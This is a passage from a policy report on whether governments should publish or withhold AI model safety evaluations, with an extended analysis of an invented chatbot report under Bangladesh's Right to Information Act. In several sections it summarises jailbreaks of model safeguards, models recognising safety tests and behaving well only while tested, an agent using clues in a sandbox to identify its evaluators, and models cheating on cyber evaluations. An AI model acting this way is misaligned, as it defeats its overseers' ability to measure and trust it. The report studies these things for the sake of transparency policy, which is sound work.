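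Officials have also refused to disclose basic facts about AI that the government uses. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* described a request for the name of the AI program helping to analyse submissions to the Strategic Defence Review. Officials withheld information on three of five questions under section 22 (information due for later publication), section 26(1)(b) (the armed forces' capability) and section 43(2). They claimed naming the program would be likely to prejudice "operational capability". A name could help an attacker choose a method, but it would also let outsiders check whether the product had known faults.

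### What the testers publish unasked

AISI named the models in its December 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra models, but it does not always do so. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could learn that a model had weak safeguards but not which company had made it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems and mostly described trends across them. Describing trends is a reasonable way to show how fast abilities are growing, but it is little use to a hospital deciding which model to buy.

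It is also hard to tell how many tests go unreported. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to officials cited in MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, but it published fewer than 16 reports in that time. Some of the missing results may have appeared in papers that cover several models, or gone only to the developers.

The gap between evaluations completed and evaluations made public is wider in the United States. The American testing centre announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. The centre's news page, which goes back to 2024, has about half a dozen items on tests of particular models. A few of these may cover several evaluations each, but most of the 40 do not seem to have led to any publication.

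On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, added that the centre was expected to keep testing internally. According to the Journal, the order came amid worries that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind it.

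In a letter of 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to reverse the decision and have the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and did not ask for classified findings. He argued that published tests help American researchers and developers, and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

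The pause was never complete. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story, and later one of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was wrong about Chinese models, though it may well be right about American ones.

Policy and law both favour this pattern. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". Both GLM models are open-weight, so the centre can download them without signing an agreement, and Z.ai has no confidential submission to protect and no access to withdraw. The result is still lopsided, because Americans can read their government's account of the flaws in a Chinese model that few of them use, but not its account of the models they use on their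 phones.

The centre can publish results for American models when it wants to, as it did in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. When attacked with a common method for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The published figures gave the public a fair idea of how the safeguards compared without revealing a new way to defeat them.

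NIST appears to have left the results of an earlier American test unpublished for political reasons. In October 2024 it helped run an exercise at a conference in Virginia in which teams of researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had written up the results but never published them, and that people familiar with the matter blamed fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. FOIA does not allow an agency to withhold records for that reason. NIST could try Exemption 5 if the report was still a draft, but it would have to release any facts that could be separated out, and it would be hard to classify an exercise held at a conference.

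A request for a list of the centre's 40 evaluations, with only dates and model names, would take less work to process than a request for the reports. It would also force the government to decide whether the existence of a test is secret.

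## The security reasons for withholding an AI evaluation

Officials who want to withhold an AI evaluation can point to six kinds of harm. Publication could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, expose a flaw in a safeguard before the developer has fixed it, spoil a test, reveal secret intelligence, inform a rival state, or lead a developer to stop cooperating with the government. All six can be real, but they rarely arise from the same pages of a report, and they last anywhere from weeks to decades. The loss of cooperation is mainly a commercial problem, even when officials describe it as a security one.

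Government testers mostly favour publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, recommends transparency by default. It recommends withholding three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous contents, insights gained from attacking a model if they would help malicious people, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data.

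### Weapons and attack instructions

Testers may need detailed questions with correct answers to find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The answer key can be more dangerous than anything the model writes, because experts have checked it. Transcripts can be dangerous too. According to NIST, developers often give the American testing centre models with reduced or no safeguards, so its files may contain answers that are hard to get from the public version.

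Few readers of such a file would want to misuse it, and fewer still would have the materials and skill. But one success could kill many people, so even a small probability is enough to justify secrecy. The danger also persists because the chemistry does not change, whereas instructions for attacking a particular computer system lose most of their value once the owner repairs it.

Publishing a model's score is much less risky than publishing the test questions, because knowing that a model answered 70% of them correctly doesn't teach a reader any chemistry. ISED Canada suggests that testers withhold a hazardous dataset but explain how they created and validated it, perhaps using invented examples.

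Even a careful summary may become riskier as AI improves. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published work testing whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, withholding a tool's code gives little protection if the summary describes how the tool works. Officials should therefore judge a summary by what a reader could reconstruct from it with a good AI agent, rather than unaided.

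Outside scientists have a serious complaint about this kind of secrecy because it prevents them from checking the result. Suppose a government restricts a model because its testers found that the model would help amateurs make weapons. A chemist might suspect that the test questions covered only textbook facts, but could not prove it without seeing them.

Vetted reviewers could partly solve the problem of checking a withheld evaluation. ISED Canada would allow testers to share hazardous data with people who have a legitimate need for it, after careful checks. A government could give the full file to scientists who had no part in the test, then publish their names and their verdict. This is weaker than ordinary scientific replication, and it would be of little use if officials chose only reviewers likely to agree with them.

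### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Publishing one that still works could do harm within hours, because anyone with an account could copy it.

Some dangerous people are already looking for ways to jailbreak AI models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

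The dangerous parts of an evaluation are the exact prompts, the harmful replies and any description of the method detailed enough to repeat the attack. Knowing only that a safeguard failed helps an attacker little. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), AISI found in December 2025 that the safeguards on every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. Most attackers would have assumed this already. In February 2026 AISI went further and published an account of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

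In principle the need for secrecy ends when the developer fixes the weakness, but some developers respond slowly or not at all. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would give dangerous help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

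Many smaller companies have no way to receive reports of flaws. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. If a government promises to keep a weakness secret until the developer fixes it, the developer can keep it secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

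Open-weight models raise another difficulty, because a developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, which Khanna (2026) quoted in a letter to the US commerce secretary. Rather than wait indefinitely for a fix, the testers published the general finding, which a company running the model could use to decide whether to add its own protections.

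Secrecy about jailbreaks can also do more to protect a developer's reputation than to protect the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even weaknesses it has already fixed, unless it consents. A government that accepted similar terms for its own tests could not tell the public about a serious past failure without the developer's consent.

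A developer can fairly leave out prompts and technical detail, because the description of an old jailbreak may help attackers find a new one, but this does not justify hiding that the failure happened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers before then.

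### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

People who find flaws in ordinary software have long had to balance the same risks. They usually report a flaw privately, give the software's maker a fixed time to repair it, and then publish the details whether or not the maker has acted.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the maker finishes the repair in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial addition to this policy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, the team now publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

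Within a week of finding a serious weakness, an AI testing body could likewise name the model, describe the weakness briefly and set a date for a fuller account. Developers might object that the notice would attract attackers. Willis expected some extra attention too, but argued that the existence of flaws no longer surprises anyone. Now that AISI has found every system it tested to be vulnerable, flaws in AI safeguards also seem unsurprising.

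Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit for disclosure. On 1 January 2027, this will fall to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. A software maker that is close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a fix is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

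The company also publishes evidence of findings that it is still keeping secret. For each one, Anthropic (2026) posts a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the finding. Changing a single letter of the text produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. When the company later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches the one posted earlier. The list of hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

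A government could post a hash for every evaluation it withholds, though this would not force it to release any of them. The hashes would show how many evaluations there were and make it hard for anyone to soften a report before its release. Officials would need a separate hash for each section, since removing one dangerous paragraph would change the hash of the whole document.

Deadlines also work less well in practice. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and the software's maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Strict deadlines would therefore reveal many flaws that attackers could still use. But earlier in the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed within the 90-day limit, and complained that the policy contained too many caveats. A deadline does not bind a finder who can extend it at will, so a public body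 would need an outsider to approve extensions.

Even intelligence agencies can start from a presumption of disclosure. In 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, described how it decides whether to reveal flaws it discovers. It has an unusual motive to keep them secret, because spies can use them to gather intelligence. Euronews (2018) reported that the centre nevertheless disclosed flaws by default, and that its technical director, Ian Levy, said there had "got to be a good reason not to disclose". By 2025 the centre and AISI were interested in applying the approach to AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

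The comparison with software is limited because a company can often repair faulty code completely, while a change to an AI safeguard may only make an attack more difficult. A disclosure deadline therefore suits a general account of a jailbreak better than the prompts themselves, and it does not suit weapons instructions at all.

### Test questions and models that recognise tests

A test can lose its value if its questions become public, because they may enter the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may repeat an answer it has learned instead of working it out, which would make it look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities. A worse mistake is possible on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, where contamination could make it look safer than it is.

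Researchers at Scale, the company behind the DualChem question set, measured the effect in 2024. They wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. Many leading models showed little or no drop, so testers cannot assume that contamination explains every high score.

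*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk. The network's members include the British and American governments. ISED Canada adds that holding back only a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar examples for training. Testers still disagree about how much to hold back.

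Even if a government withholds test questions from the public, the developer may be able to record them when testers send them to a model on the developer's own servers. The developer has the strongest motive to train on the questions, so a government that withholds a test because it might leak should be able to explain how it keeps the questions from the developer.

Models may also recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Officials may therefore want to withhold the wording of test scenarios and details of the computers that run them.

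Withholding those details offers limited protection, because a model can also find clues in the test itself, and keeping a report secret does not remove them. In April 2026 AISI reported testing an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent used clues inside the sandbox to identify AISI by name, infer who its human operator was and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research.

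Published solutions are a more obvious risk. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, and a model with internet access might look up an answer. But once nearly every leading model gets full marks, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and testers lose little by releasing it unless its replacement uses very similar questions.

The main argument against keeping test questions secret is that secrecy can hide a poor test. The answer key may contain errors, or the testers may have stopped the model too soon. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, so a low score may result from a low limit rather than a weak model.

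Testers can publish most of the information a reader needs to spot such problems without spoiling the test, including the computing limit, the number of questions, the scoring method and the margin of error. In ISED Canada's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a plausible range of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be better. Testers can also release a sample of questions and let an independent expert inspect the rest. Contamination is primarily a scientific reason for secrecy, and becomes a security reason only when the test guards against a serious danger.

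### Classified and foreign information

An evaluation can contain intelligence that the testers did not collect. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group is trying to make a particular chemical, and asks testers to find out whether AI models would help. Publishing the question could reveal what the agency knows, and perhaps who told it. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where NIST's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and where evaluators from other agencies may take part.

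The sensitive parts of an evaluation are usually the threat scenario and the choice of questions, and sometimes the score at which officials start to worry. Outsiders cannot estimate how likely harm from disclosure is. How long the harm lasts varies. An informant may be at risk for life, while a secret about a software flaw may lose its value once the maker fixes it.

A summary can avoid most of the harm if testers plan for one. They can put classified material in a separate annex from the start and write the main report without it. Separating the two afterwards is harder, because the classified material may already have shaped every conclusion.

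The reason for withholding information supplied by a foreign government needs closer questioning. There is a security reason to withhold an ally's report if it would expose an informant, but only a diplomatic one if the ally doesn't want to embarrass one of its companies. Officials may fairly argue that an offended ally will share less intelligence later, but they should say what they expect to lose. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is evidence that two governments can agree on text to publish.

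Classified evaluations are a problem because the public cannot judge the people in charge of them. The June executive order gave the National Security Agency a leading role in assessing frontier models. Some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that the civilian testing centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. If so, a cyber test could become secret because a different agency ran it, even though its contents were no more dangerous.

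The order's pre-release review is meant to give developers time to repair flaws, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That is a good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is repaired, but not to keep the reviewers' findings secret permanently.

Officials have been reluctant to release even the rules for testing. Protect Democracy, which requested the White House framework in August, later sued. The group was concerned that the framework could be used to hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

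None of this proves corruption. But the rules for choosing and judging models are unlikely to be mostly intelligence material, and outsiders who can't see them can't tell whether officials treat one company more leniently than its rivals.

Governments can answer that a judge or commissioner with security clearance can read the withheld evaluation. This kind of review is a good way to catch a false claim of secrecy. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe to use, unless the reviewer can also publish a plain statement of the result.

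### What a rival state could learn

The June order makes it American policy to protect the country's technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary. Budd (2026), the senator who urged the government to resume publishing evaluations, also accepted that adversaries might try to extract American technology. A detailed report on an unreleased American model could show Chinese developers which abilities are achievable and which methods drew them out. A report on a Chinese model could show its developer which faults to fix.

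Once a model is on sale, this harm becomes much less likely, because a rival can buy access and run its own tests. The harm also fades quickly. Khanna cited experts who think China may trail the United States by only three to six months, so a result that would have helped a rival in January may add nothing to what it knows by August.

Britain has decided it can safely publish broad findings. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* disclosed that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A rival could learn from this how fast the field is moving, but not how to keep up. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists public understanding, trust and responsible debate among the reasons for publishing.

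In June, by contrast, the United States reportedly halted public reports on AI capabilities. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the halt intensified a debate in Washington about who should assess powerful AI and how to balance innovation with national security. As Budd's objection to the halt implies, withholding the findings from China also withholds them from American researchers and companies.

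The rival-state argument is weakest when the withheld findings are about the rival's own propaganda. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports in August that the centre had stopped publishing results on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Such tests measure how far a model repeats the party's positions or censors other views, and the Chinese government already knows what it censors. Khanna asked the commerce secretary to explain by 1 September why the centre had been unable to publish its assessments.

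Officials could argue that publishing the questions would show Chinese developers how to disguise a model's bias. That would justify withholding the questions but not the overall result. If officials wanted to avoid offending Beijing, they should defend the withholding on diplomatic grounds.

### Trade secrets and access to models

Testers may receive a developer's notes on how a model works, how its safeguards operate or when it will go on sale. A competitor could profit from these notes, so the developer has a legitimate interest in keeping them private, often until the model is out of date. A few pages may also be dangerous to publish. A detailed plan of a safeguard, for example, could help an attacker defeat it, which is a security reason to withhold the plan no matter who owns it.

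By contrast, publishing a bad test score may cost the company sales, but one purpose of testing is to help customers avoid weak products.

Governments have a better argument when they say that publication could lead companies to deny them access to models. Testing is largely voluntary, and a government that cannot test a model before release may miss a serious danger. The reported refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic in September make this harm plausible, and Kelly noted that Anthropic's refusal was its second within a month. But the harm would come from a company's decision to withdraw, not from anything a reader could do with the report.

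The British record does not show that secrecy keeps developers cooperative. Until December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This did not prevent the reported refusals nine months later. Those refusals did not end cooperation for long, since AISI was able to report on OpenAI's Astra models in December. Other factors may have influenced the companies, so these two episodes cannot settle whether secrecy helps.

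A government need not treat a company's first request for confidentiality as final, because such demands can also soften. Tech Brew reported that partners who used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software flaws initially asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later adapted the agreements so that participants could share important information more widely with people defending computer systems.

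Critics of these arrangements object that the company being tested can end up deciding what the public learns about it. ABC News reported fears that the American centre's findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the technology industry. It contrasted AI testing with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars, analyse the results and share them with the public. Carmakers cannot easily prevent this because the government can buy their cars for testing.

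The same is true of an AI model that is already on sale or free to download. The cooperation argument is therefore weak for those models and much stronger for unreleased ones, or for versions without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Even then, a promise to protect the developer's technical notes and disclose nothing before release would meet most of its legitimate concerns.

Before testing begins, officials could agree with the developer on which results they will publish and when. ISED Canada also recommends that testers disclose their relationship with the developer. In a government report, that disclosure should include whether the developer saw a draft and what changes it requested.

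## One evaluation report under four exemption designs

Usually only a few pages of an evaluation are dangerous to publish, so it matters a great deal whether a law lets officials withhold just those pages. This section uses an invented report to compare how different laws would treat the same text.

### The sample report

Neither this report nor the AI model in it is real. An office in Bangladesh's technology ministry has tested Heron, a foreign company's chatbot that public hospitals are thinking of using. Its report has eight parts:

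- The model and dates. The office tested Heron 2 from 3 to 21 August.
- The method. Testers put each question to Heron ten times, with a fixed limit on computing power. Two paragraphs, copied from the developer's notes, explain how Heron's safeguards work.
- The test questions. There are 300 on chemistry, with an expert's answers.
- The overall scores. Heron answered 64% of the questions correctly and refused 88% of harmful requests.
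- A hazardous finding. Heron corrected a mistake in a recipe for a toxic gas, and the report reproduces the correction.
- An unfixed safeguard weakness. One way of wording a request gets past Heron's refusals. The developer knows about it but has not fixed it.
- Information from a foreign partner. Another government's testing institute supplied two pages of its own results, marked secret.
- Advice to ministers. The office recommends that hospitals wait until the developer has fixed the weakness.

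The table shows what a citizen would get under four simplified laws if officials applied each one honestly. One law excludes the testing office altogether. Another has class exemptions for test results, business secrets, foreign information and advice to ministers. A third has a harm test and requires partial disclosure. The last keeps those two rules and adds a public-interest override and an outside reviewer who can read the whole report.

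| Part | Office excluded | Class exemptions | Harm test, partial disclosure | Harm test, partial disclosure, override, outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Withheld | Released | Released | Released |
| Method | Withheld | Mostly released | Mostly released | Mostly released |
| Test questions | Withheld | Disputed | Withheld | Withheld |
| Overall scores | Withheld | Withheld | Released | Released |
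| Hazardous finding | Withheld | Withheld | Conclusion only | Conclusion only |
| Unfixed weakness | Withheld | Withheld | Disputed | Its existence only |
| Foreign partner's pages | Withheld | Withheld | Disputed | Disputed |
| Advice to ministers | Withheld | Withheld | Disputed | Probably released |

The class exemptions give the oddest results. They keep Heron's harmless scores secret because a score is plainly a test result. The office might have to release the test questions, which are far more dangerous, because it had them before the test began. An official would argue that the answer key is part of the results, and a sensible reviewer would want to agree. Drafters could add a class for test questions, but it would also cover harmless ones.

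Under a harm test, the hardest part to judge is the sentence recording that Heron has an unfixed weakness, because it might attract attackers but would give them little information. If the law requires only a possibility of harm, the officials can probably withhold the sentence, because the hospitals' need to know doesn't count. With an override, that need is weighed against the harm, so the sentence should be released while the wording that defeats the safeguard stays secret.

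The foreign partner's pages are in dispute under both harm tests because the likely damage depends on the partner. A government that has already published similar results would have little reason to object, but one that supplied the pages on a firm promise of secrecy might stop sharing. Even under a public-interest override, the case for disclosure would not necessarily outweigh that loss.

The argument over the advice is mostly about timing. Officials may write less frankly if they expect newspapers to print their advice the following week, which is a reasonable worry while ministers are still deciding. That worry is much weaker once hospitals are using Heron, and patients then have a strong interest in knowing that the testers advised against it.

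Adding an override and a reviewer to the harm test changes only two rows of the table, but the table shows only what happens when officials are honest. If the office hid a poor refusal score by calling it a hazardous finding, a reviewer could read the report and see that the finding was only a percentage.

### The report under Bangladesh's Act

The Right to Information Act matches none of these four laws, because section 7 mixes class exemptions with harm tests. The invented office is not on the Schedule, so it would have to answer a request and could withhold information only under a clause of section 7.

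| Part | Likeliest ground for withholding it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | None | Released |
| Method | Clause (d), for the developer's notes | Mostly released |
| Test questions | Clause (a), (d) or (i) | Mostly withheld |
| Overall scores | Clause (o) | Disputed |
| Hazardous finding | Clause (a), (i) or (o) | Withheld |
| Unfixed weakness | Clause (a) or (o) | Withheld, perhaps even its existence |
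| Foreign partner's pages | Clause (c) | Withheld |
| Advice to ministers | Clause (t), or the exclusion of note-sheets | Depends on the type of document |

Clause (o) fits an AI evaluation better than any other exemption in the Act. In the Government of Bangladesh's English text, it covers information "generated through technical or scientific experiment" that is "expedient to keep secret for strategic or commercial reasons". Heron's scores, the hazardous finding and the safeguard weakness meet the first condition because they came out of the tests, unlike the dates, the method and the test questions.

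The second condition is easy to meet. Clause (a) would require the office to explain how a score of 64% might threaten Bangladesh's security, whereas clause (o) only requires it to explain why secrecy would be useful. It might say that the ministry is negotiating a price with Heron's developer, or that it doesn't want to annoy a company whose next model it hopes to test. Neither reason involves harm to the public, but "strategic or commercial" is broad enough to cover both. A reviewer has little to check, because secrecy is nearly always expedient for the body that wants it.

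An officer could therefore use clause (o) to avoid the Information Commission's 2022 decision on police statistics, which involved only clauses that depend on harm. Heron's scores are equally harmless totals, but their harmlessness may not matter under clause (o).

The Bangla text, which prevails over the English, gives the applicant one argument. It refers to "strategic and commercial" reasons where the English has "or", so on a literal reading the office would need both. A court might reject this reading, since the Act uses "and" loosely elsewhere. But the Bangla is also wider than the English in one respect, because it covers information obtained by research, which need not involve an experiment.

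It is unclear how officials use clause (o) in practice, because authorities did not report citing it in 2023. Even if the office could withhold the scores, the partial-disclosure rule would still require it to release the dates and most of the method.

### What the developer can protect

Clause (d) covers commercial secrets, copyright and intellectual property, but only if publication may "affect the intellectual property right of a third party". The Bangla verb translated as "affect" is closer to "damage". The two paragraphs on Heron's safeguards could qualify if a trade secret counts as an intellectual property right, which the Act leaves unclear. A poor refusal score would not qualify, because publishing it could reduce the developer's sales but would not damage its intellectual property rights.

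India's equivalent is wider. Alaya Legal's *PUBLIC AUTHORITY* (2019), a law firm's commentary, quotes the exemption as covering information whose disclosure "would harm the competitive position of a third party", unless a larger public interest justifies release. Disclosing a poor score could easily cause such harm, so an Indian official could treat the score as exempt, but would then have to consider whether the interests of the hospitals and their patients justify releasing it.

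A Queensland exemption also requires an effect on business. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's *45 Matter relating to trade secrets, business affairs and research*, it protects commercially valuable information, other than trade secrets, if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to destroy or diminish" that value. Bangladesh's clause (d) requires an effect on intellectual property. But this requirement does little to help the applicant when the information comes from a test, because the office can instead cite "commercial reasons" under clause (o) without showing that anyone would lose money.

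The grounds for withholding the chemistry questions depend on who wrote them. If a private company did, clause (d) might protect its copyright. If the office did, it would need clause (a), or clause (i) on danger to life, and neither fits the harmless questions well. An official might also try to stretch clause (s), which covers advance information about examination papers. The drafters were surely thinking of school and civil-service exams, but the Bangla word, *porikkha*, can also mean a test or an experiment.

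Section 9(8) lets the developer object before an officer releases material that the developer considers secret. It applies to information that the developer supplied or has an interest in. The officer must send a notice within five working days, and the developer can reply in writing or orally. The sub-section sets no deadline for the reply, though the officer's deadline keeps running.

The High Court Division of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh interpreted this rule in the dispute over political parties' accounts, *Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Information Commission & anr* (2016). The judges linked the "secret information" in section 9(8) to clauses (c), (d), (o) and (r) of section 7. The parties had never told the Election Commission that their accounts were confidential, so it did not need to consult them. It did so anyway and released only the accounts of the three parties that agreed.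 The judges held that an authority must consider a third party's opinion but make its own decision.

Heron's developer should therefore get a notice about any notes it has marked secret, and about the scores if it has told the office that it considers them secret too. The foreign institute should probably get one as well, because clause (c) is on the court's list. The office could still release the material over their objections. But the judgment may help less with AI tests than with party accounts. The judges relied on the parties' legal duty to file their accounts, which was partly meant to ensure transparency, whereas Heron's developer gave the office access voluntarily.

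The judges also treated the refusal as unlawful because the Election Commission had not obtained the Information Commission's prior approval. On that reading, the office would need approval to withhold any part of the Heron report, including the scores. However, an applicant might have to go to court to enforce this requirement. Badiul Alam Majumdar first asked for the accounts in June 2013 and did not get his judgment until February 2016, and Heron would be obsolete after a similar wait.

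### A private laboratory

Suppose the ministry had hired a private laboratory to test Heron. The laboratory would be an authority under section 2(b)(vi) only if its work counted as a public function. Deciding whether a chatbot is safe for public hospitals looks more like a public function than running the tests does, especially if the ministry adopts the laboratory's verdict. In April 2026 TI-Bangladesh asked for the Act to cover private entities working under government contracts or approvals, so it may doubt that the present wording clearly covers them.

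If the laboratory is an authority, a citizen can ask it for the raw transcripts, which the ministry may never have received. The laboratory also could not use clause (d) to withhold the test questions on the ground of its own copyright, because under section 2(i) the authority that provides information cannot be a "third party". If the citizen asked the ministry for the same questions, the laboratory would be a third party and clause (d) could apply. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this difference.

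### Advice and note-sheets

Whether the government must release the advice depends largely on the kind of document it is in. If officials wrote it on a note-sheet, the applicant has no right to it. If it went to the cabinet, clause (t) covers it, although the government may disclose the reasons for a decision after making it. A memo to the technology minister that never reached the cabinet falls under neither rule. Clause (o) is also a poor match, because a recommendation is not the result of an experiment. The ministry would therefore probably have to release the memo without its dangerous details.

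Officials who understood this would use a note-sheet. The amending ordinance that lapsed in April would not have stopped them because, according to BSS, it kept note-sheets outside the definition of information. TI-Bangladesh wants a new law to include them. There may be an opportunity to do so, because the parliamentary committee that held the ordinance back also recommended strengthening it, according to Prothom Alo's *Interim govt’s 133 ordinances*.

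### The same report from a listed body

Now suppose the government adds the testing office to the Schedule the day before the citizen's request arrives. The Act no longer applies to the office's copy of the report, even though the report has not changed. The office can withhold the test dates along with the gas recipe, without citing clause (o), separating the harmless pages, consulting the developer or getting the Commission's approval.

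The Act would still cover the ministry's own copies. If the office had sent the minister a memo with its advice, the citizen could learn from the ministry that the testers wanted hospitals to wait, but could not see the full results behind the advice.

If the request had arrived before the office joined the list, the position would be less clear, because the Act has no rule for pending requests. The applicant could argue that the right to an answer arose on the day of the request. The office would point to the words "shall not apply" in section 32.

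A finding of misconduct is a harder test of the exclusion. Suppose the report has an extra page showing that the testers measured a refusal score of 58% and an official changed it to 88%.

An ordinary office should have to release that page. Clauses (l) and (m) might justify delaying its release during an investigation, but no clause protects misconduct itself. The office could try to black out the true score under clause (o), since 58% is a test result. The public would then learn that an official had changed the figure, but not by how much.

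For a listed body, the outcome depends on the official's motive. If the developer paid for the change, the page concerns corruption inside the office, so the exception in section 32 applies and the office can release the page with the Commission's approval. The true and false scores should also be released, because they are evidence of what the bribe bought, but the chemistry questions would not be. The office could still argue that section 7 applies again, because the exception lifts only the exclusion in section 32, and cite clause (o) to withhold the true score.

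If the official changed the score to spare a minister embarrassment, and no money was involved, the page might stay secret because the Right to Information Act does not define corruption. The Commission could read the word broadly, as any abuse of office, or limit it to offences under the country's anti-corruption law. If the official had typed the wrong number by mistake, the exception would not apply, and the office could keep the page secret while hospitals relied on the false score.

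## Whether the Bangladesh Act is a good precedent

Bangladesh's Act is a poor precedent for exempting an AI testing body from public-access law. It is a better one for withholding particular pages, because even the army and the ministry of defence can withhold information only when a clause covers it. A brief search in December 2026 found no scholar or official comparing AI evaluations with the security exemptions in access laws, so the comparison is this report's own and is untested by critics.

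### Three meanings of precedent

In law, a precedent is usually a decision that later courts must follow. The Act does not bind courts outside Bangladesh. A British tribunal or an American judge deciding whether to release an AI evaluation would apply their own country's statute and could ignore section 32.

People also cite a precedent as evidence that something is acceptable. A minister who wanted to exclude a testing body could point out that Bangladesh's parliament accepted a list of excluded security agencies, that India's had done so four years earlier, and that Britain excludes MI5. These examples are fair evidence that legislatures tolerate secrecy for spies, but little evidence about testing bodies, which nobody in Dhaka had in mind in 2009. Bangladesh's parliament also largely inherited the law. Murad and Hoque recount that a transitional government drafted it and issued it as an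 ordinance in October 2008, and that the newly elected parliament passed it the following March. And if acceptance by other legislatures counts in favour of a provision, the same reasoning applies to every provision, including the public-interest override, which most access laws passed since 1990 contain and Bangladesh's does not.

A precedent is most useful when other countries can study its results. Section 32 has been in force for 17 years, but the listed agencies don't have to report requests. Nobody outside them knows what the exclusion has kept secret or what harm it has prevented, so a government can't cite it as a success. There is a little more evidence about Section 7, chiefly the Information Commission's 2022 decision that the police had to release their arrest statistics.

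### The argument for withholding

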